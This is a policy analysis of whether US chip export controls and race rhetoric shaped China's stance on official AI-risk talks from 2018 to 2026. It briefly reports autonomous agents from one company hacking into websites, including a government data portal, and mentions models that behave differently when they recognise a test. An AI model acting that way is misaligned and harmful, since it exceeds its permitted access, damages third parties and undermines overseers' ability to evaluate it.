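The fullest case comes from Sebastian Mallaby, who debates it with McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). Mallaby supported the controls in 2022. He came to doubt them after DeepSeek produced a strong model in early 2025 and after he visited China and heard academics and company heads debating how to align AI with human intentions. *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that he later argued in *The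 New York Times* that the controls had failed.

In the debate, Mallaby says that the Biden administration faced two dangers in 2022, that China might obtain powerful AI and that the technology might spread to terrorists and rogue states. Washington chose to hold back China, and he thinks it had to choose between the two because China would not help stop the spread if it were cut off from chips.

Mallaby is most worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off copies that others control. He contrasts this with a cyberattack in Mexico, where Anthropic and OpenAI were able to cut off the attackers' access to their models. He argues that if the United States alone banned powerful open models, people would use Chinese ones, but that if both countries agreed to limit them, they could impose the limit on nearly everyone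 else, because other countries depend on American chips. His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear power if they did not build weapons.

Mallaby would offer looser export controls in return, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Triolo's proposal for chips that run finished models is a smaller step in the same direction. Neither man says how many chips China would receive or how Washington would check that China kept its promises.

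### The case against

McGuire replies that the Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China and rejected the idea. Officials thought it would be much riskier than keeping a large American lead, and they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. McGuire says the United States would have ended up giving away its technology "and then losing in the end", as he believes had happened with other technologies. He also thinks the controls address Mallaby's concern, because the best open models come from China and slowing Chinese developers slows the development of models that terrorists could download.

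This is a recollection from 2026 by someone who helped make the policy. If it is accurate, officials knew when they wrote the rules that controls might reduce Chinese cooperation, and they judged the loss small because they expected little cooperation anyway. McGuire also argues that governments do not need concessions to cooperate on shared dangers, since none of them wants AI to make biological weapons easy to build. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than twenty years after other states had agreed on it, which makes Mallaby's precedent less encouraging.

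Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes the trade for a different reason. He thinks AI safety is a difficult, changing problem that a government will handle badly if it takes it up as a half-hearted concession. If looser controls are all that Chinese officials want, he writes, "we should walk away". He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security and the two exchange testing methods. He thinks the Americans can learn from the talks without trusting Chinese assurances, because a detailed conversation reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

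Singer also rejects the trade, and thinks Washington no longer needs it to get a serious conversation. He cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, which had results that Jack Clark of Anthropic described as similar to his own company's. If Chinese researchers already worry about extreme risks, Washington would be making a concession to get something that Beijing has its own reasons to do. This argument applies better to testing than to limits on development, which Chinese companies might resist even if their scientists were worried.

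MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the safety talks. They also say American negotiators should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models or press China to give up open-source development, because Beijing would see this as a way to limit its competitiveness. This advice conflicts with Mallaby's bargain. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies use them to spread their technology abroad, so China would give up a great deal by making the promise he wants.

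Anthropic goes further and treats the controls as a safety measure. According to Domino Theory, the company, which competes with Chinese firms, argues that if Chinese models caught up, firms in both countries would rush products to market and both governments would hesitate to regulate. This argument implies that even a sincere Chinese promise might not offset the pressure from looser controls.

A bargain would also be hard to enforce. If China quietly weakened its safety testing, Washington could not take back the chips it had already delivered. China, in turn, would risk Washington withdrawing a licence for future deliveries after Chinese companies had changed their plans to suit the agreement. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity understanding as deals that Washington came to regret.

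Washington has already eased some chip controls without an AI safety deal. The H200 terms described in the Fudan paper include no Chinese commitment on AI safety.

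## What happened around each change in the controls, 2018 to 2025

If the chip controls determined Beijing's stance, Chinese officials should have become less cooperative on AI risk after each tightening and more cooperative after each relaxation. If threat rhetoric determined it, their behaviour should have changed as talk of an AI race spread. If Beijing had its own reasons for reluctance, neither the controls nor the rhetoric should have made much difference.

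Timing alone cannot show whether export controls or threat rhetoric explains China's reluctance. Washington often changed its rules and its language in the same months, and elections, summits and arms sales also affected what Beijing did. We also cannot compare China's conduct in official talks on AI risk before and after the October 2022 controls, because the two governments held no such talks until after that date.

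The last column of the table gives the explanation that each episode seems to favour at first sight.

| Episode | Controls | Rhetoric | What Beijing did next on AI risk | Seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Ban on sales to ZTE, lifted after three months; restrictions on Huawei from 2019 | In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warns about China's progress | No official dialogue, but Chinese experts hold regular unofficial talks with Americans from 2019 | Beijing's own reasons |
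| October 2022 | First broad chip rule | Sullivan calls for "as large a lead as possible" | No official talks for thirteen months; unofficial talks continue | Controls |
| October 2023 | Tightening that closes loopholes | Race talk spreads after ChatGPT, while officials speak of "guardrails" | Signs the Bletchley declaration and agrees at Woodside to official talks | Neither controls nor rhetoric |
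| November 2024 | Existing controls stay in place | A commission urges Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI | Xi joins Biden in affirming human control over nuclear launch decisions | Neither controls nor rhetoric |
| December 2024 | New limits on memory and chipmaking tools | Washington says openly that it wants to slow China's advanced AI | No official talks on AI risk for seventeen months | Controls |
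| 2025 | H20 chip ban in April, reversed in August | The AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance | Seeks looser chip controls in trade talks and agrees a truce at Busan; no official talks on AI risk | Rhetoric, through its effect on Washington |

### Company bans and unofficial talks, 2018 to 2021

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, which almost collapsed, according to Fortune's *Trump Blacklisted Huawei After China Trade War Negotiations Stalled* (2019). Trump reversed the ban at Xi's request, and the department formally ended it on 13 July, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2018) recorded. Some officials then hesitated to act against Huawei because they feared that Trump would undo any action as a favour to Xi or trade it away for Chinese purchases of soybeans.

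Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after trade negotiations stalled. This was milder than the ZTE ban, but many observers thought it might cripple one of China's most successful companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s new chokehold on Huawei threatens the telecom firm* (2019). In 2020 BIS went further and required a licence from any firm worldwide that used American technology to make chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

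Chinese leaders learned from the ZTE case that a personal request to an American president could remove an export control. That may be partly why Chinese officials kept raising chips later, even after the Americans declared the subject closed.

Five months after the Huawei listing, on 23 October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution opened a Track II dialogue on AI and security in Beijing. They had held five rounds by the end of October 2021, according to CISS (2021). In the fifth, Chinese and American experts compared definitions of military terms and worked through five imagined crises involving autonomous weapons. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead, moderated that session, although Washington had put his university, the National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List in 2015 for its part in China's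 supercomputing programmes.

Official contact was more limited. From 2019 the two governments discussed AI principles and military uses at the United Nations and the G20, China-US Focus reports, but they had no bilateral channel. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 final report, says China had resisted American attempts to set up a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade. In the year before the report, however, the commission had seen growing signs that China wanted formal talks on military AI. Its main evidence was that Chinese experts had been active in several unofficial dialogues.

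China resisted strategic dialogue long before the chip rules, which supports the view that Beijing had its own reasons. But such dialogues had mostly dealt with nuclear weapons, where China objects that the American arsenal is much larger. Its refusal there is a poor guide to how it would have treated AI. Chinese scholars' interest in talks on military AI is also uncertain evidence of Beijing's position, because scholars cannot commit their government. The controls of this period also differed in kind from the later ones. A ban on selling parts to one telecoms company gave Beijing a grievance but did not limit the computing power of AI developers across China.

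The commission's report also makes it hard to date the rhetoric separately from the controls. The commission recommended that Washington adopt as formal policy the practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. It also urged Washington to seek a Chinese pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Washington pursued both recommendations over the next three years. The commission evidently thought the United States could restrict China's chip industry while negotiating with Beijing about AI.

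### October 2022 and the thirteen months after it

Beijing responded to the first broad rule with economic measures. By October 2023, China had written a right to take countermeasures into law, banned some products of the American memory maker Micron, and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which chip and battery makers need. Rhodium Group lists these steps and concludes that they did little to moderate American policy.

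None of Beijing's responses to the October 2022 rule concerned AI risk, because it had no official talks on the subject to cancel. The controls may not explain why thirteen months passed between the rule and the Woodside agreement. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, few leaders anywhere treated AI risk as a matter for summits. Relations had also been bad since Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August, and American cabinet members resumed regular visits to Beijing only in June 2023, so a government that wanted to talk about AI would have had few chances to arrange it.

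The unofficial dialogue offers a better comparison, since it ran both before and after the rule. The Tsinghua centre CISS counted nine rounds by February 2024 in *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). In January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence who led the US delegation, put the total at eleven, according to Brookings (2025). So the experts met about once every six months both in the first two years and in the next three, most of which fell after the rule. They also kept up the detailed work. Each side proposed terms for a shared glossary of military AI, and by February 2023, four months after the rule, they had agreed joint interpretations of 25 of them.

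The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels and researchers from institutes that advise the government, so officials must at least have tolerated the meetings. Their participation suggests that the rule did not turn Beijing against discussing AI with Americans. It is weaker evidence about official talks, where delegates speak for their states and concessions can be binding.

### The tightening of October 2023

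About two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rule on 17 October 2023, China signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States. Within a month of the new rule, Xi agreed at Woodside to official talks. If tighter controls made Beijing unwilling to engage, that reluctance should have appeared in those weeks.

Contacts on AI increased after the new rules, although analysts had good reason to expect a worse reaction. In its note on the rules, Rhodium wondered whether "a cornered Beijing" would show its displeasure by ignoring American appeals for guardrails, the channels meant to keep competition from turning into conflict, and thought Washington's faith in them might be premature. Sullivan met Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024 and afterwards expected the AI dialogue to start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’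 discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. The dialogue opened in Geneva in May. China also co-sponsored an American-led resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly that year, Siddiqui and colleagues note.

The controls may still have mattered, despite this order of events. Governments prepare summits for months, and Xi would have lost much more than an AI dialogue by cancelling the Woodside meeting over a chip rule. AI was one of seven things the two leaders announced there, according to DefenseScoop (2024), so Beijing may have accepted the AI dialogue as part of a general repair of relations. One of the American cabinet visits that summer had also led to a working group in which the two sides could explain their intentions on export controls, so the October rule may have angered Chinese officials without surprising them.

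China also committed itself to fairly little in those weeks. The Bletchley declaration is general, and agreeing to talk commits nobody to a result. Beijing was more selective when others asked for something specific. By June 2024 more than 50 governments supported an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China-US Focus reported that China had declined to sign it. China also stayed out of the governments' statement at Seoul. Beijing did not reject the UN resolution, which Washington wrote, but it had more influence at the UN, and the resolution emphasised sustainable development, which Chinese officials like to discuss.

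The tightening may even have made Beijing keener to meet, because a government that wants a restriction lifted needs somewhere to ask. In Geneva the Chinese side raised the restrictions and also proposed joint research and development on AI, which American officials had already ruled out. If Chinese leaders agreed to the dialogue partly to seek relief from the controls, then the controls helped bring about the meeting and shaped what the Chinese side said.

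Xi's agreement to talks after the October 2023 controls is therefore strong evidence against the claim that chip controls stop China from meeting, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they make Beijing unwilling to accept limits. The rhetoric explanation has a similar problem, since Americans were already talking about a race when Xi agreed.

### Lima and the December controls

Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when the broad controls had been in force for two years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks modest and the statement the most significant of them. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*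 (2026).

The statement closely resembles the pledge the NSCAI recommended in 2021. The commission accepted that nobody could verify such a promise but still expected some benefit, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear launch systems has less reason to automate its own.

The promise is also narrower than some accounts suggest. The wording Sullivan quotes covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so either country could still use AI to spot incoming missiles or filter false alarms, tasks the NSCAI thought AI should help with. The Los Angeles Times wrote more broadly that both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

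The promise is narrow, but it is useful evidence. The negotiation lasted more than a year, so it must have begun around the time of the October 2023 tightening or earlier, and it continued after Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. The two sides reached agreement even as American talk of a race grew.

The Lima agreement may not show that controls and cooperation are compatible. Biden had only two months left in office, so Xi could agree to a general principle with him without having to discuss what came next.

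The United States tightened the controls again on 2 December, within weeks of Lima. Beijing then restricted exports of critical minerals and opened an investigation into an acquisition Nvidia had made four years earlier. CSIS interpreted this as a move from "strategic restraint to active countermeasures". But Rhodium had described Chinese retaliation as "on full display" more than a year before, and Beijing retaliated through trade and regulation in both periods, so its tactics had changed less than CSIS suggested.

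The two governments then held no official talks on AI risk until May 2026, so December 2024 is the episode that best fits the controls explanation. But Trump replaced Biden seven weeks after the rule, and a new administration can let a dialogue lapse without the other side doing anything. The promised second round of talks still had no date. Chinese participation continued where it did not depend on the White House. In February 2025, China took part in the Paris summit, and the Tsinghua centre and Brookings planned to hold their next round alongside the Munich Security Conference.

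The tightenings of October 2023 and December 2024 were similar, since both closed gaps in the earlier rules. An agreement to talk came a month after the first, but a gap of seventeen months followed the second. The rules themselves are unlikely to explain this difference, and the most obvious change between the two periods was the American administration.

### A chip ban and its reversal in 2025

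The US both tightened and loosened the controls in 2025, which should make that year a better test than the others. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In August it allowed them again, along with sales of a comparable AMD chip, on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds.

The Congressional Research Service describes a similar reversal on chip design software. BIS told the software's makers that they needed a licence to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. BIS also reportedly held back new controls during the tariff talks. But Washington tightened other restrictions, adding 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March and another 23 in September.

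Relaxing the controls did not bring the AI talks back. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20, effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and announced in September that the company had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. Beijing also pressed Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China might use the security concerns to obtain better chips and more information about the technology.

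Concessions on chips may still improve AI talks. Washington offered the H20 as part of a trade bargain, asked for nothing on AI safety in return, and kept the ban on much stronger chips. The concession was small and of a kind Beijing did not much want, so Beijing's response is little evidence of what it would do if offered a larger one.

Beijing also had a more effective way to get restrictions lifted. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said that when China pushed back hard, Trump wanted to de-escalate as quickly as possible. In autumn 2025 China announced what Sullivan called "extreme" new export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, according to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026). If Beijing could win concessions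 within weeks by restricting rare earths, it had little reason to use an AI dialogue as leverage, particularly one that Washington did not seem to want.

### The missing talks of 2025

American officials' attitudes may explain the lack of talks better than anything Beijing did. Sullivan, who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, told the Los Angeles Times that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues note that the administration avoided the word "safety" altogether. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they regarded AI as a race with a single winner.

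If Mehta is right, race framing impeded the talks in 2025 mainly by making Washington uninterested, whether or not Chinese officials reacted to it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits this explanation. American officials hardened their language in the plan, which described a race for dominance, the same summer they loosened a control by allowing the H20 sales, and the talks did not resume.

Sullivan has a reason to blame his successors, because he had helped start the dialogue that they let lapse. He also did not say whether Beijing had asked for a second round. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, faults the Biden administration. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called its one official AI dialogue "shambolic" and said that poor diplomatic preparation had left the two sides expecting different agendas. Trump's officials inherited a channel that had met once and disappointed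 the American participants.

The gap also began before Trump took office. AI Safety in China describes a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety, counted from the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The freeze was not complete, since the Lima statement came during it, but the Biden administration did not manage to hold a second round in the eight months it had left after Geneva. Beijing may have been slow to agree to a date, and both sides may have waited because of the American election.

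Chinese and American experts outside government wanted more official contact during the gap. In October 2025, the month of the Busan meeting, former officials, academics and people from industry in both countries discussed chips, AI and proposals for more communication between the two governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). The previous round took place a year earlier, before Trump's return and the H20 ban. These meetings make it harder to attribute the silence to a general Chinese refusal to discuss AI with Americans, though they do not show what Xi would have agreed to in 2025.

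## The talks of 2026, held while the controls stayed in place

The two governments resumed official talks on AI risk in 2026, although Washington kept most of its chip controls and added a major one in November. The year is a better test than 2025 of whether the controls keep Beijing away from such talks, because the American government, which had shown little interest in talking in 2025, now wanted to talk, giving Chinese officials a chance to refuse.

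### The May summit in Beijing

Anthropic released Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments, in April 2026. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing the next month, officials quietly explored setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A senior American official said the White House wanted to use the summit to "open up a conversation" but had not decided how formal the channel would be. Sullivan had found Trump's incoming team uninterested in the dialogue, but he said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

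Washington did not soften its complaints about China to get the talks. In April the White House's science and technology office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers). It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

After the summit, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but had announced few details by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). Jeannette Chu, who dealt with export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience that month that Washington learned where China was going with AI by talking. Without talks, she said, Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks are strong evidence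 for the Chinese experts who fear that American testers would collect intelligence.

### New York and Washington in September

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the first session in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng far outranked Yang Tao, the department head who had led the Chinese side in Geneva. But he was already in New York for the trade talks, so his rank is weak evidence that Beijing had come to care more about AI risk.

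US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said nobody raised export controls in the AI session, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Greer also said the American side had excluded all export controls that were "national security issues" from that week's trade talks. Beijing described the AI session as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

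Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a list of eight results, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The list did not mention export controls or any other American technology restrictions. The two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

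Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told The Korea Times that the silence was "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. The newspaper also reported that, according to former Biden officials, the Chinese side in Geneva had tied progress on AI safety to removing the controls. This goes further than the complaint in China's Geneva readout. Beijing dropped a condition between 2024 and 2026 if the officials' account is accurate, but only stopped protesting if they exaggerated.

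The silence may also have been less complete than it looked. Greer is the only named participant who described the New York session, and an American trade negotiator has reason to show that he made no concessions. Triolo thought Beijing had probably sought assurances that week that no new controls were coming. He added that neither government would admit to progress on chips, because critics at home would call it a concession. On the day the ministry published its list, Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI, which The Korea Times interpreted as a reference to the restrictions.

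The agreements required little of either government. An emergency channel needs a definition of an emergency, and Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He also asked who would answer at each end.

The two governments needed a channel. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it was unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A government can join a channel like this without limiting its own AI.

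In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So Chinese reluctance alone cannot explain the lack of commitments at the Washington summit.

American specialists did not expect commitments soon. At a Brookings discussion in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data such negotiations need. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan suggested technical exchanges instead, for example on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Chan wanted the two sides to start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of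 it already public. He thought the official dialogue mattered even if it began small, because it gave people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

### The data-centre rule and Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

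Two days later, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, complained that Washington's deeds contradicted its words because it was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial connected chips with the AI talks, but it still supported the dialogue and did not make one a condition for the other.

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced the rule on overseas data centres, which limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Straits Times reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Xiao Qian had advised against imposing new restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington announced the rule three days before the presidents met, and a round of AI talks was due the same month.

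Xi went ahead with the meeting on 19 November. He welcomed Trump at the airport, which The Straits Times reported he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new curbs, joined Trump at the meeting. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI. Xi also said they should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, probably referring to the rule.

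Beijing has reacted very differently to other provocations. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although climate had nothing to do with the dispute. In November 2026 the American measure was aimed at Chinese AI itself, yet Beijing kept the AI talks and issued its threat through the commerce ministry. Xi did have other reasons to avoid a quarrel that week, because he was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders and a cancelled meeting with Trump would have spoiled the event.

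The meeting may also have produced a new understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Such an agreement would cover much more than the Lima statement of 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

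However, the two governments have given few details of the understanding so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account said that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American administration has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has described how anyone would monitor compliance.

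### Since Shenzhen

The two governments confirmed a second session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had already held several rounds of preparation on the agenda, participants and topics. On 24 November, Abiri, the Peking University law teacher who has criticised talk of an AI race, proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks closer to rules. It is unclear whether the session went ahead. Two previews of the next presidential meeting, published in early December, do not mention it.

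Trade relations worsened in the meantime. On 1 December China's commerce ministry answered an American warning to businesses about new Chinese laws with a list of grievances, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry said that Washington had restricted remote access to overseas computing power in an attempt to suppress China's AI development. It also listed American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and more than 20 measures by the US telecoms regulator since the Busan truce. Beijing announced export controls on certain walking robots, to start on 29 December, and Reuters expected curbs on some AI products to follow, according to the German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

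Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The investor article lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan among the subjects, so the meeting is the first chance to see whether the presidents will put the military understanding in writing. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the dispute over chips could flare up soon afterwards.

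### Alarm at Mythos

The release of Mythos, a model that could break into government, bank and hospital systems, best explains the timing of the May agreement. The presidents had met in Busan in October 2025 without reviving the AI talks, and the release was the main new event between then and the preparations for May.

It also fits Sullivan's account of Geneva, where Chinese officials found American warnings about loss of control abstract. A hacking tool is a more concrete danger, and it threatens China's networks whatever its officials think about AGI. Beijing may have cared all along about risks it could recognise and had little to say about the others. That would support the view that its caution in 2024 came from its own assessment of the danger.

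However, Mythos changed Washington's position at least as much as Beijing's. The Trump administration had been uninterested in talks before a White House official announced the search for a channel. According to Chan, Trump's confidence in the US lead also gave him more room to approve the talks.

Alarm does not explain why the Chinese side left chips out. If an American model had just shown what a company with abundant compute could do, a Chinese official might have wanted better chips even more. Some heads of Chinese laboratories complained that spring that they lacked compute, according to Remler.

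### Confidence in Chinese chips

Chan attributed the silence to Beijing's greater comfort with the existing controls. The 2022 rule may have surprised Chinese leaders, he said, but the country had since made real progress on a domestic supply chain. Triolo agreed that Beijing was probably pleased with how its chip industry had done.

Figures from TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, give this some support. It expects Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers falls from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent. The exact level is uncertain, because TrendForce's figures imply that Chinese suppliers already had about two-thirds of the market in 2025, whereas the Fudan researchers put Chinese-made chips at just over 41 percent of that year's shipments.

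Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence, because it meant giving up computing power. Chinese officials resisted when Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang pressed them to let the chip in, and later allowed a few companies to buy it in capped quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge in the first half of the year for unsold stock. A government desperate for computing power would probably have let its companies buy as many chips as they could get.

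But market share measures who sells the chips, not how many there are. Foreign suppliers could lose share in China because Washington keeps their best products out, and Chinese firms could take 80 percent of the market while the total supply of chips remains much too small, as McGuire's low estimate of Chinese output implies. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind".

American chips also still matter a great deal in China. Smuggled ones may provide up to a third of the country's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Prospect's *Jensen Huang*. About 1.5 million Chinese developers have reportedly signed up for Nvidia's software tools. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, alarm spread in China that developers might lose access to those tools. (Nvidia later reinstated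 him.) The commerce ministry's anger at the data-centre rule also suggests that China still needs American chips, since a country with enough chips at home would care less about renting them in Indonesia or Malaysia.

The controls may also have changed how Chinese firms develop AI. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers "forked" open language-model projects, or copied the code to work on their own version. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The gap was widest around export controls on computing power. After the 2022 rule, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

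The study cannot rule out other causes for the association it finds, and both countries had encouraged open-source AI before the controls. But if the study is right, chip restrictions made open models more valuable to China as insurance against being cut off. That would make Mallaby's bargain harder to strike, because he wants Beijing to limit those models.

The confidence explanation does not refute the charge that Washington's controls did harm. If Beijing stopped complaining because the controls hurt less, then the hurt was part of why it had complained in Geneva. Beijing became easier to deal with as Chinese firms found other chips, as supporters of the chip explanation would have predicted.

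### Rare earths and rapport

Beijing had also found that restricting rare earths was a better way to resist the controls than an AI dialogue. In September Triolo said that Chinese officials regarded any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and would retaliate strongly by restricting rare earths and the equipment used to process them. He expected trouble over the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their limits on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

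The November rule was an early test of his prediction. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but by early December it had extended its suspension of some rare-earth restrictions until January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington still complained that China had not eased supplies to American companies as it had promised. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing might hold back because new restrictions on rare earths would wreck the truce. China's leverage over minerals therefore helps explain why it did not use the AI talks to punish Washington. It is a poor explanation for why the talks resumed, because Beijing had used the same leverage in autumn 2025 and no AI talks followed.

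Rapport between the presidents has the same weakness as an explanation, since Trump and Xi got on well enough in Busan to agree a truce, though it may explain Beijing's patience in Shenzhen. Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" and thought Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on a divided administration, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said the Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, were likely to push for stricter chip controls from January. On this account, Xi was friendly because he feared more controls, so his warmth doesn't show that he had stopped caring about them.

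Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but thought summits would not change the American decision to compete with China.

### The American refusal

Greer said the controls were not up for discussion, but Washington's refusal alone does not explain why Beijing dropped the issue in 2026. American officials had taken the same position before Geneva, and the Chinese delegation raised the restrictions there anyway, so something else must have changed by 2026.

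The setting may explain part of the change. In Geneva the delegation had come to discuss only AI, and faced no trade negotiator. In 2026 AI was one item in a broad trade consultation, led on both sides by officials who also handled tariffs and rare earths, and Beijing could raise its complaints about chips at other times and through other ministries. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep the AI talks from turning into a trade negotiation, but including them in one seems to have kept chips out of the AI session.

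The American refusal also makes the silence weaker evidence of Beijing's views. Chinese officials may still believe that Washington should loosen the controls before China accepts any limit on its own models. They had no need to say so in September, because nobody asked them to accept such a limit.

### Race talk in a year of talks

American rhetoric changed in 2026, but mostly outside government. Some heads of American AI laboratories called for slower development, after years of industry warnings about losing to China. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang had told Washington that "America Must Win the AI War". On 22 November 2026, as chief AI officer at Meta, he published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and that researchers needed to leave their "default path". The essay came three days after the Shenzhen meeting, so it cannot have influenced the talks there.

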